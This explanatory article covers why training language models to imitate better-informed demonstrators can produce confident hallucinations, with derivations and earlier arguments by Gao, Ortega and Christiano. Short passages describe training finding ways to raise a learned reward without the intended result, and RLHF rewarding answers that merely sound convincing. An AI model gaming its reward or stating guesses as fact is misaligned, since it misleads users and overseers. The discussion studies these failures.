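# The argument that imitating better-informed demonstrators teaches language models to hallucinate

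## What are behavior cloning, reinforcement learning and hallucination?

Developers commonly teach a language model to answer questions by training it to copy correct answers that people have written. In April 2023, John Schulman of OpenAI argued that this can make the model less truthful, even though every answer in the training set may be true.

His explanation depends on the difference between two ways of training a model and the difference between the probabilities a model computes and the words it writes.

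### Pretraining

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model first learns these probabilities in a stage of training called pretraining. Developers run it over a very large collection of text and, at each position, adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write the objective as minimizing the average penalty $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the texts $x$ in the collection, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the text. This penalty is small when the probability is high and grows without limit as the probability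 nears zero.

The model picks up facts by learning to predict the next word. It predicts the word after "The capital of Mongolia is" better if its weights somehow encode the answer. Its stored knowledge is the set of facts it can draw from its weights, without a document or a search. The training text mentions a capital city many times, but a private person's birthday once or never. The text also has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI noted in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper.

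A pretrained model continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay that retells Schulman's argument at more length, Goldberg (2023) points out that such a model may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark on how important the question is, because all of these follow questions in ordinary writing. Getting the model to answer every time takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material.

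### Behavior cloning

The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts together with good answers from a demonstrator, the person or model whose answers the training copies. They then adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT maximizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

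where the sum runs over the demonstrator's prompt-answer pairs. The logarithm of a whole answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so SFT is the next-token exercise of pretraining over again, on different text.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Mongolia, and the model gives the demonstrator's answer, Ulaanbaatar, a probability of 0.2. If training raises that probability to 0.9, its logarithm rises from about −1.6 to about −0.1, which adds 1.5 to the total. Because probabilities add up to one, the combined probability of all other answers must fall, and "I don't know" can be one of the answers that become less likely.

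*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties SFT to behavior cloning, an older method in which a system learns from an expert's example without a score for its performance. For language models, the two terms mean the same thing. OpenAI used the term "behavior cloning" in *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, for the stage that trained the model to reproduce human demonstrators' commands.

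The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects training only through the choice of demonstrator. It also has no term for what information the model had already stored, so it treats an answer the model could have produced unaided the same way as one that corresponds to nothing in its weights.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) drops the requirement to match a demonstrator. Developers supply the prompts, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training shifts the weights towards answers that scored well. The quantity to maximize is the average reward of the model's own output:

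$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the answer $y$ is sampled from the model itself. In the simplest version, which *Select and Improve* (2026) uses, the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Specialists sometimes reserve the name RL for particular algorithms, but Goldberg applies it to any method that uses an outside score on the model's own answers, and that broad sense is enough for the argument about hallucination.

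Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT mathematically as an unusual form of RL. The model samples an answer and receives a reward only if it exactly matches the demonstrator's. The reward is one divided by the probability the model gave that answer, so it is 2 for an answer with a probability of 50% and 100 for one with a probability of 1%. The model samples the second answer 50 times less often, but the reward is 50 times larger, so the average reward is the same. SFT therefore pushes the model toward the demonstrator's answer at full strength, however low its probability. In ordinary RL, an answer that the model almost never produces almost never receives a reward.

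A program can supply the score for an arithmetic problem, but no such program exists for most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers use human judgment. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), including Schulman, used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an instruction-following model called InstructGPT.

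They began with SFT, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave six pairwise comparisons at the low end and 36 at the high end. On these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. For each pair its training minimizes

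$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores amount to a prediction that contractors would split evenly. A lead of 1 predicts that they would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

In the last step, the InstructGPT team ran RL on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score the responses. They subtracted a KL penalty from each score, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the SFT version. This form of RLHF therefore starts from a behavior-cloned model and discourages large departures from it.

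RLHF therefore maximizes a prediction of which answer a contractor would like better. The reward model learns some preference for accuracy from contractors who look things up, but none from those who cannot tell a right date from a wrong one. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

### Three kinds of request

Goldberg divides requests to a language model into three kinds. In text-grounded requests, the user supplies a document and wants a summary, a translation or an answer found in it. Knowledge-seeking requests are questions, such as "What are common causes of flu", that the model should answer truthfully from its stored knowledge. Creative requests are for a story or something similar.

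The argument concerns knowledge-seeking questions, such as what causes flu. A demonstrator answers from memory or a search, while the model has only its weights, and nobody has a list of the facts they share. Summarizing a document is different because the model has the same document in its input, so the demonstrator's answer need not contain anything the model lacks. Writing a story is also different, because a story has no true version that the model could get wrong.

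Evidence about hallucination on one kind of request also transfers poorly to another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models both on long answers that had to stick to a supplied document and on factual questions with no document or search to help. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% with the document and 30.6% without, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% with and 57.1% without. The two tests differ in difficulty and marking, so the gap between one model's two scores means little, but a single underlying ability would not easily explain why the models' ranking reverses. This matters when reading older results, because Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations only on tasks such as summarization, where the output should add nothing to the input.

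### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. For example, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

The three answers were all different, so at least two were wrong, yet each was just a date with no sign of doubt.

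Researchers also use "hallucination" for output that departs from a text the model was given. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a faithfulness hallucination. In its example, a supplied passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountains. The survey's other category, factuality hallucination, covers claims that conflict with real-world facts or that nobody can verify. This is the kind that knowledge-seeking questions bring out.

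The words "presented as fact" matter in the definition. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose reserving the term for confident errors, arguing that a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis the user can check. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, likewise define hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods".

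Abstention means declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain when they should. Under its marking instructions, "I don't know", "I am not sure" and replies that point out a fault in the question count as abstention, but a direct answer without caveats does not.

Abstention makes accuracy alone a poor guide to truthfulness. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

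| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

Overall, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%.

### Calibration, and the gap between probability and wording

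A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so a model can be calibrated without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in identifying which answers are wrong.

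A model's confidence in this sense is a number inside the computation that the reader never sees. Suppose a model is asked what year a small railway station opened, and it puts 40% on 1887, 20% on 1888, 15% on 1891 and the rest on other years. If it always takes the most probable continuation, it writes "The station opened in 1887." It would write the same sentence if the probability were 99%. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so that answers it holds at 40% are right four times in ten, six in ten such replies will be false and show no sign of doubt. The model could have conveyed its doubt by writing "Probably 1887, but I'm not sure", or avoided the risk of a false answer by writing "I don't know".

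Researchers can measure this gap. One way to estimate the model's internal confidence, used in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), is to sample many responses to the same question and see how often they avoid contradicting the answer. Unlike the raw probability of one string of tokens, this method treats "1887" and "in the year 1887" as the same claim. Researchers also rate how decisive the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. *MetaFaith* (2025) then scores a response as one minus the average distance between decisiveness and confidence across its assertions. The flat sentence about the station, with decisiveness 1 and confidence 0.4, scores 0.4. A hedge that readers took to mean 40% would score 1, even if the station had opened in 1891, because the measure compares the wording with the model's own confidence, not with the facts.

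Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically use confident wording even when their internal uncertainty is high. The SFT objective would not prevent this, because it trains the model on the demonstrator's wording as well as the facts, and a demonstrator who has just looked up the opening date has no reason to write "probably".

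## What did John Schulman argue in 2023, and who argued it before him?

On 19 April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its work on ChatGPT, gave a public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley. In the recording, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), he argues that behavior cloning alone cannot get rid of hallucination, and that RLHF can make a model more truthful and better at expressing doubt. The AI news site The Decoder gives the lecture's title as "RL and Truthfulness - Towards TruthGPT", a reference to the honest language model that Elon Musk wanted to build. According to the chapter marks on the UC Berkeley EECS video, the argument runs from about three and a half minutes to about 32, when he turns to other remedies, and takes up roughly half of the 64-minute recording.

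### Two kinds of hallucination

Schulman first divided hallucinations into pattern completion and wrong guesses. He used "pattern completion" for cases where the model continues in the manner of the text so far when it should break off. According to The Decoder, this covers failing to express uncertainty, failing to question a premise in the prompt, and continuing an earlier mistake. For example, a model asked why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity may supply reasons, although he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. A model that gives a wrong birth year in the first paragraph of a biography may later use it to calculate the person's age.

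The two kinds of hallucination overlap, since a wrong guess stated without hedging is also a failure to express uncertainty, but they need different fixes. A model can learn to hedge, correct a premise and admit an error. Wrong guesses go away only if the model learns the missing fact or stops guessing, and if it stops guessing, it also loses the guesses that would have been right.

### A graph that fine-tuning learns to read

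To explain where the problem comes from, Schulman compared a model's stored knowledge to a knowledge graph, a database in which labeled links connect one thing to another. For example, a link labeled "genre" might connect *Star Wars* to science fiction. In this comparison, pretraining fills in the graph, and fine-tuning teaches the model a function that uses the graph to predict tokens, much as a short program might look things up in a large database. The comparison is a simplification, since no language model contains a literal graph of this kind, but it distinguishes what a model has stored from how it uses it.

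He illustrated this with two questions about films. Suppose the fine-tuning set contains "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". A pretrained model already has this link in its graph, so the example teaches it to find the answer there and give it, without adding any information.

Suppose the set also asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a character in *Star Wars*, and gives the correct answer, "Solo". If the film appeared nowhere in the pretraining text, the graph has no link to the answer. Training still rewards the model for producing the title, and Schulman argued that this teaches it to answer even when it lacks the information. The example is slightly awkward, because the model might well guess the film's name from the question. The opening date of a railway station would be a clearer example, since the question would not suggest the answer.

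Training that makes "Solo" more probable could change the model in two ways. It could add the missing link, which would teach the model the title and do no harm. Or it could alter the function, making the model more likely to name a title when it finds no link. Schulman's argument holds only if much of the change is of the second kind and the new tendency carries over to questions outside the training set. A developer may train on thousands of such pairs, and a habit that spread from them would do far more damage than any single pair.

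Schulman also described a mirror case, in which training leads a model to withhold what it knows. The Decoder attributes this to training on "incorrect answers", which is loose. The clearer case is a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" in reply to a question that the model could have answered. Setting the demonstrator's reply against the model's knowledge gives four combinations:

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know it |
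|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator gives the answer | Learns to use what it has stored | Learns to answer without knowing |
| Demonstrator writes "I don't know" | Learns to withhold | Learns to abstain |

Only the top left and bottom right cases teach what the developer wants. To produce only those, the demonstrator would have to fit each answer to what the model knows, but the workers who write and rate training answers usually don't know what the model knows. A set of answers that suits one model can also teach the wrong behavior to another with different stored knowledge. Schulman extended the point to training sets that other models write, using the one behind Stanford's Alpaca as his example, and predicted that a small model trained on a larger model's output would hallucinate more.

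### Learning to hedge and learning when to hedge

Training can teach a model to abstain in the right places only if the model can tell its knowledge from its guesses. Schulman thought models could do this, at least for simple questions. In his view, they seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, so they could in principle put their uncertainty into words.

Schulman proposed using behavior cloning and RL for different parts of the problem. Developers should include demonstrations that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, and behavior cloning can teach the model to produce such replies. Cloning does not teach the model when they are appropriate, because a demonstrator's "I'm not sure" reflects the demonstrator's doubts, which the model has no reason to share. RL would teach the model when to give these replies, or what Schulman called the "behavioral boundaries",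 because it scores answers that the model itself has produced. It then penalizes confident guesses that turn out wrong, and whether an answer is a guess depends only on what the model knows.

The demonstrations are still useful under this plan, because a model that never writes "I don't know" is never rewarded for it. Goldberg makes this point and suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstention before RL.

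Schulman then described considerable difficulties with his scheme. It is fairly straightforward for short questions, where a scorer can mark an answer right or wrong. But ChatGPT mostly writes long answers, which usually mix true statements with false ones. In an extreme case, a 100-line program contains one mistake. Some statements also mislead without being false. It is therefore hard to assign a long answer the numerical score for correctness or informativeness that RL requires.

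Schulman also argued that the reward model OpenAI used at the time gave no effective signal of how much better or more correct the preferred answer was. Its scores reflect how reliably people would choose one answer over another, so a small improvement that everyone notices can raise the score more than removing a serious error that few people spot. To learn when to hedge instead of answering, a model would need to be penalized more for a confident falsehood than for admitting ignorance.

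Schulman argued that the people doing the ranking were another weak point because they often lacked the information to check a statement, so RLHF rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". He worried that this would also make it harder for models to produce new knowledge, since a correct prediction may sound unconvincing at first. He suggested using other AI models to help with training and checking, because human labelers were finding it hard to keep up.

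These concessions narrow the claim a good deal. Schulman argued that RL could teach a model when to answer if the reward depended on truth, but in the RLHF of 2023 it depended on human approval. He also saw a role for retrieval, in which the model looks up sources and cites them, as in OpenAI's earlier WebGPT project and the ChatGPT browser plugin. Retrieval doesn't fix the training problem, but it reduces how often the model has to rely on its stored knowledge.

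### Earlier statements of the argument

OpenAI (2022) had published the central idea five months before the lecture, in the November 2022 post that introduced ChatGPT. The post, whose acknowledgments list Schulman first, gave three reasons why it was hard to stop the system writing plausible but incorrect answers. One was that supervised training misleads the model, because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows" and not on what the demonstrator knows. The other two were problems with the likely remedy: RL training had no source of truth to draw on, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.

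A fuller version dates from December 2021. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that a cloned model will be systematically overconfident wherever the demonstrator knows more than it does, and underconfident wherever the demonstrator knows less. (Gao and Schulman published a paper together the following year, on what happens when training pushes too hard on a reward model's score.)

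Gao's main example is about asking for information. Someone with plenty of common sense seldom needs to ask about everyday matters. A model with less common sense should ask more often, but cloning trains it to ask exactly as often as the person did. When the person would have gone ahead without asking, the model does too, even though it lacks information the person had. Gao showed with a one-line probability identity that this is equivalent to guessing the missing information and then acting as though the guess were an observation.

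When the model knows more than the demonstrator, it makes the opposite error. It gathers information it does not need and then discards it, so its decision is as poor as the person's. Gao considered this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and may lead developers to underrate what the model can do. The same model can make both errors in different subjects.

The post also covers cases where the model and demonstrator have the same information but differ in how well they can reason from it. Suppose a task involves arithmetic, and there is a small penalty for using a calculator. A person who is good at mental arithmetic will rarely use it. A model that copies this person but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too seldom and get sums wrong, while a model that is better at arithmetic than the person will use it too often. Additional documents would not help, because nothing is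 missing from the input. For language models, this extends the argument from dates and film titles to proofs, estimates and code, where a demonstrator may write in one line a result that the model could not have reached in one line.

Gao was most troubled that the failure gives no warning, since an answer that contains a guess looks just like one that doesn't. Developers could in theory put everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt, but people rely on far more background than they could list. When developers leave something out, the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". Gao expected the problem to persist even in models with superhuman ability, because the cloning objective does not reward calibration at any scale.

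Gao was more guarded about RL as a remedy than Schulman would be. An agent that is too confident or not confident enough earns less reward, so RL does push towards calibration. But a hand-written or learned reward only approximates what the developers want, and training may find ways to raise the reward without giving them that. A system trained by cloning and then RL could have the problems of either method, both, or neither, depending on how far the RL goes. Gao was also doubtful about the usual KL penalty. It penalizes a change that repairs calibration as much as any other change, so a penalty strong enough to stop the system from exploiting the reward may also preserve the overconfidence. Gao hoped for a penalty that would penalize repairs to calibration lightly and everything else heavily, but did not say how to build one.

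Gao and Schulman also blame different stages of training. Schulman argued that models gain knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on unsuitable answers makes them use it badly. Gao counted ordinary pretrained models as behavior cloners too, because their training text is full of people demonstrating how to do things, and wrote that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already showed the problem. If Gao is right, fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know may strengthen a habit of guessing that it learned in pretraining, and better fine-tuning data alone would not remove that habit.

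A reader of Gao's post pointed to *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper that had appeared two months earlier. It describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model trained on the expert's games, but not given the prize's location, picks a box at random, because the expert chose each box half the time. The chosen box held the prize in every game the model learned from, so after picking, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, even though its real chance is one in two.

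Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world, as it could have done with the expert's. They propose having the model treat its own choices as interventions, which give it no information about where the prize was. The example also helps explain Schulman's "pattern completion". A language model that has just written "The station opened in 1887" then receives that sentence as input. In its training text, such sentences often came from people who had reason to write them, so the model continues as if the date were settled.

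The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument earlier in *Against mimicry*, an essay about machines that copy people. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; in the other 5%, the blocks fall over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person would. If the robot always knocks them over, it matches the person in 5% of trials, whereas if it stacks them slowly it never matches, because the person never does that. So by several natural measures of imitation, the robot copies the person best by failing every time.

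A language model saying "I don't know" is like the robot stacking blocks slowly. It is the right thing for the learner to do, but a well-informed demonstrator never does it. However, the robot is physically unable to stack blocks in three seconds, while a language model can write any sentence a person can, with or without the knowledge behind it. This makes the model's failures harder to see than a heap of fallen blocks. Christiano thought the sensible response was to go back to maximizing a score, either for outcomes or for how well the machine's actions reproduce the intended behavior, though he also wanted to avoid some of the dangers of doing that.

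### Goldberg's claim that RL is required

Within three days of the lecture, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg published his essay retelling its first half. Goldberg had wondered for some time why anyone would use RL on language models when it is harder and more expensive than learning from demonstrations. He discusses two other reasons for using it before Schulman's.

One argument is that cloning discourages diversity, because it penalizes a model for departing from the demonstrator's exact words even though many other wordings would do as well. Goldberg finds this intuitive but unconvincing, since supervised training works well in practice. The other argument, from learning theory, is that a learner who sees only correct examples depends on whoever picks them, and a careless or hostile teacher can leave out the ones that would have corrected a false idea. A learner who can try out an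 answer and be told it is wrong is better protected, provided the teacher replies truthfully. Goldberg accepts this as part of the explanation.

Goldberg gives Schulman's reason more weight than either of the other reasons, and states it more strongly than Schulman did. He writes that developers "must use RL training" for knowledge-seeking questions, and that the argument for this "provably holds". He argues that cloning teaches the right behavior when the model knows the demonstrator's answer. When it doesn't, the model may just memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, because fine-tuning is meant to affect questions outside the training set. Or the model may generalize and learn to make things up. By this reasoning, these examples do more harm the better the training works. Under RL, a model may at first be rewarded for some lucky guesses, but over time invented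 answers will mostly score badly, and the model will learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain.

Goldberg gives no formal proof. He gets from "cloning can teach invention" to "RL is required" by assuming that nobody knows what the model knows, but another part of his essay weakens that assumption. To avoid the cost of human scoring, he suggests letting the model write its own answer and having a second model check whether it means the same as the human reference answer. Comparing two texts is a text-grounded task, so developers can safely teach it by supervised training. A developer could also use this checker before any fine-tuning to find out which questions the model gets right, then write "I don't know" as the demonstration for the rest. Goldberg thought abstention was hard to teach by either cloning or RL, and worried that a model might overuse it.

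Under Goldberg's broad definition of RL, a developer who sorts the model's answers with a checker and then trains on the sorted set is arguably doing a kind of RL. This makes the claim that RL is required easier to defend but less informative.

Readers soon raised objections in the comments under Goldberg's essay. One argued that Schulman's picture fits only light fine-tuning, which adjusts the network's last layers and leaves the stored facts alone. If training updates all the weights, it may add the fact to the graph. Another reader said that raising the probability of "Solo" is exactly what one would want. Goldberg's distinction between memorizing and generalizing is only a partial answer, because a model may do some of each. A third reader called the argument "handwavy" and pointed out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, the supervised model hallucinated less than the RLHF model.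 Those results cover tasks such as summarization, not knowledge-seeking questions, but they are evidence against a general rule that RLHF reduces hallucination.

### Five claims to test

The argument consists of five claims. Schulman's version requires all of them, but Gao's doesn't require claim 1 because it doesn't use the knowledge graph.

1. Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to use its stored knowledge, and adds little to it. If fine-tuning adds facts easily, the model simply learns the name of the Han Solo film.

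2. Demonstrations contain facts that the model lacks, and nobody knows which ones. Among thousands of answers some such facts seem unavoidable, but developers may be able to find them by questioning the model before they train it.

3. Copying those answers teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows. This is a claim about questions outside the training set, so an experiment has to measure errors there.

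4. The model has an internal signal of what it knows. Without one, a model might learn to abstain on whole topics, but it could not separate the facts it holds from the ones it lacks.

5. RL can tie answering to that signal, and imitation cannot. The two halves need separate evidence: RL might work under a good reward and fail under the rewards that developers have, and imitation might succeed if someone fits the demonstrations to the model.

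## Why would copying a better-informed speaker produce confident guesses?

When a demonstrator knows more than the model, the model's best prediction of what the demonstrator will write spreads probability over several confident statements. A model that writes by sampling from its predictions will produce one of them. This follows from a short probability argument.

### The best available imitation

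Take the question of when a small railway station opened. Call the prompt $x$ and the demonstrator's answer $y$. The demonstrator has looked up the year and the model has never come across it, so call the year $h$, for hidden information. Write $D(y \mid x,h)$ for the probability that a demonstrator who sees both $x$ and $h$ gives answer $y$. The model $\pi$ sees only $x$. With an unlimited supply of examples, behavior cloning maximizes

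$$\sum_h P(h \mid x) \sum_y D(y \mid x,h)\,\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $P(h \mid x)$ is the share of cases with hidden information $h$ among all the cases that look the same to the model. The logarithm does not contain $h$, because the model cannot see it. Adding up over $h$ first leaves

$$\sum_y \bar D(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad \bar D(y \mid x) = \sum_h D(y \mid x,h)\,P(h \mid x).$$

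This expression is largest when $\pi$ equals $\bar D$, by Gibbs' inequality. The best imitator therefore reproduces the demonstrator's behavior averaged over everything the demonstrator might have known.

Gao's point about guessing comes from treating that average as a two-step sampling procedure. You can draw an answer from $\bar D$ by drawing a year from $P(h \mid x)$ and then writing what a demonstrator who had looked up the answer and found that year would write. Nobody who saw only the answers could tell this procedure from the clone, though the network need not carry out the two steps internally.

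Suppose the model's calibrated beliefs are 0.5 for 1887, 0.3 for 1888 and 0.2 for 1891. The demonstrator always knows the year and states it without hedging. The clone averages over what the demonstrator would write if each year were right, and none of those replies is "I don't know". So the clone always names a year, and it doesn't hedge either. It is right with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$ if it samples its answer, and half the time if it always gives its top answer.

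The training objective penalizes abstention here. If the clone shifted a tenth of the probability it gives each of the three years to "I don't know", the demonstrator's answer would become 10% less probable whatever it was, and the average log-probability would fall by about 0.105. Shifting half would lower it by 0.69. Nothing offsets these losses, because the demonstrator never abstains. Whether a 50% guess is worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the likelihood does not measure.

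### A hundred questions

Demonstrators do sometimes admit ignorance. Suppose they answer 95 of 100 questions correctly and write "I don't know" for the other five, while the model can answer only 60 without guessing. If the model learns to answer as often as they do, it gives 95 answers, and at least 35 of them are guesses. If 38% of its guesses are right, as with the station, 35 guesses produce about 13 right answers and 22 wrong ones.

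| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Clone | 73 | 22 | 5 |
| Model that answers only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 |

A test that counts only right answers would favor the clone over the cautious model.

Thirty-five guesses is the best case, because it assumes that all five abstentions fall on questions the model cannot answer. That could happen if the demonstrators abstain on the most obscure questions and the model can recognize obscurity. If nothing in a question shows whether the demonstrators can answer it, the model abstains on 5% of the questions it can answer and 5% of those it can't. It withholds three answers that it knows and guesses on 38 of the 40 that it doesn't.

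In the reverse case, the demonstrators know only 40 of the answers, all of which the model also knows, and admit ignorance on the other 60 questions. A clone that abstains 60 times withholds at least 20 answers it could have given. Knowing the year helps the model predict which year a demonstrator will name, but not whether the demonstrator will name one. If the demonstrators give mistaken answers instead of admitting ignorance, a clone that knows the correct answers still learns to reproduce the mistakes as often as they occur.

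### Good probabilities in the wrong words

Likelihood training still rewards the clone for calibrated probabilities, since any others would predict the demonstrator less well. The clone's uncertainty appears in how it spreads probability across possible answers, but each answer sounds confident because the clone is imitating a demonstrator who had no doubt.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a version of this for language models. When a teacher sees context that the student lacks, the best student matches the teacher's next-token probabilities averaged over that context. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is at least as large as the teacher's average uncertainty. Training also cannot remove all of the loss, and what remains equals the information that the hidden context carries about the teacher's next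 token. In the station example, each possible demonstrator has zero uncertainty, while the clone's uncertainty and the remaining loss are both about 1.5 bits, equivalent to one and a half coin flips.

In practice, the student's probabilities may still be overconfident, as well as its wording, because the proof assumes that the student fits the average exactly. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves that, under a certain condition, a student trained on one sampled answer per prompt, as in most fine-tuning sets, will on average have a narrower spread than its teacher. The condition held in nearly all of the paper's tests.

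### Two versions of the argument

The averaging result is part of Gao's version of the argument, which holds however much data the developers collect. More examples only bring the clone closer to $\bar D$, which already contains the confident guesses. Schulman and Goldberg's version is about the general rule a model learns from a small fine-tuning set.

Gao's version assumes that training comes close to its optimum and that the relevant information stays hidden. The second assumption can fail for factual questions. The station's opening year never changes, so unlimited training on that one question would teach the model the year. The averaging result applies to questions that training never covered, or covered too little for the model to store the answer. For those, $P(h \mid x)$ has to stand for the model's beliefs about an unfamiliar station, based on what it has learned about others. This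 is a looser use of the formula than in a game with a face-down card, and the proof doesn't guarantee that a real network will generalize this way.

The average also depends on who the demonstrators are. Pretraining text includes people who hedge, and if a prompt shows that the writer has not looked anything up, the best prediction contains more hedging. The model learns how often writers in that situation hedge, which may not match how much information the model itself lacks. The error would disappear only where the writer's knowledge happened to match the model's, or where the prompt revealed the hidden information.

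Three rules that a model might learn from fine-tuning illustrate Schulman and Goldberg's version of the argument. The model could answer every question without hedging, answer when it knows and otherwise abstain, or memorize the answers in the training set. On a question that the model can already answer, all three rules fit the demonstration about equally well. On the station question, whose correct answer is 1887, answering without hedging gives a log loss of 0.69. A model that abstains 99% of the time on questions it can't answer, and otherwise guesses, gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.005, which is a log loss of 5.3. Memorizing the answer gives a log loss near zero.

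Examples with unknown answers therefore count heavily against the rule that developers want. They could lead the model either to guess or to memorize, and the theory cannot predict which. This version of the argument fails if the model mostly memorizes. Researchers have directly tested which happens by fine-tuning models on facts the models did not know.

The same comparison also shows a limit to cleaning up the data. If developers remove every example that the model cannot answer, a model that always answers flatly will fit the remaining examples as well as one that answers only when it knows. Training then no longer pushes the model to guess, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain either, so the model may keep whatever habit it learned in pretraining.

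A small dataset can cause another kind of overconfidence, which averaging alone does not predict. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) study a simple setting in which the clone keeps a table of how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. If a state appears only once in the data, the clone always repeats the action taken there. They prove that in some problems, unless the dataset is large enough, the clone has at least a 50% chance of ruling out every near-optimal strategy. RL that relies on the clone's own attempts then cannot find one. They propose training on the range of behavior that the demonstrator might plausibly have shown, given the data, which widens the clone's choices where examples are scarce. A language model doesn't start from an empty table, and pretraining leaves some probability on "I don't know". But the result shows why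 removing an answer from a model's repertoire can hurt later training.

### The imitation gap

Robotics researchers ran into the same problem earlier, because they often train a robot to copy a planning program that can see the whole map. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. The paper proves that in each situation, the ideal clone averages the teacher's choices over all the situations that look the same to the student. This is the same formula as for $\bar D$, with a robot's movements in place of sentences.

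Their example of four doors closely resembles the problem of abstention. One of three unlocked doors hides a reward of 2, and the other two each hide a penalty of 2. The fourth door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code, which stays the same from game to game. A teacher who knows where the prize is opens the right unlocked door every time. A student who copies this teacher opens an unlocked door at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. The student would do best to learn the code, but the teacher never opens the fourth door.

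"I don't know" corresponds to the door with the code. Weihs and colleagues point out that imitation followed by RL is worse in this game than RL from the start, because the student has to unlearn the copied behavior and then find the code by chance. The search is easier for a language model, which is far more likely to produce "I don't know" by chance than a long code, because the phrase is short and common in ordinary text.

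The gap also appeared in trained agents. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see in a grid world with limited visibility, and trained each combination of teacher and student 25 times. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther. But the largest differences in visibility did not always do the most damage, so the size of the difference only roughly predicts the harm.

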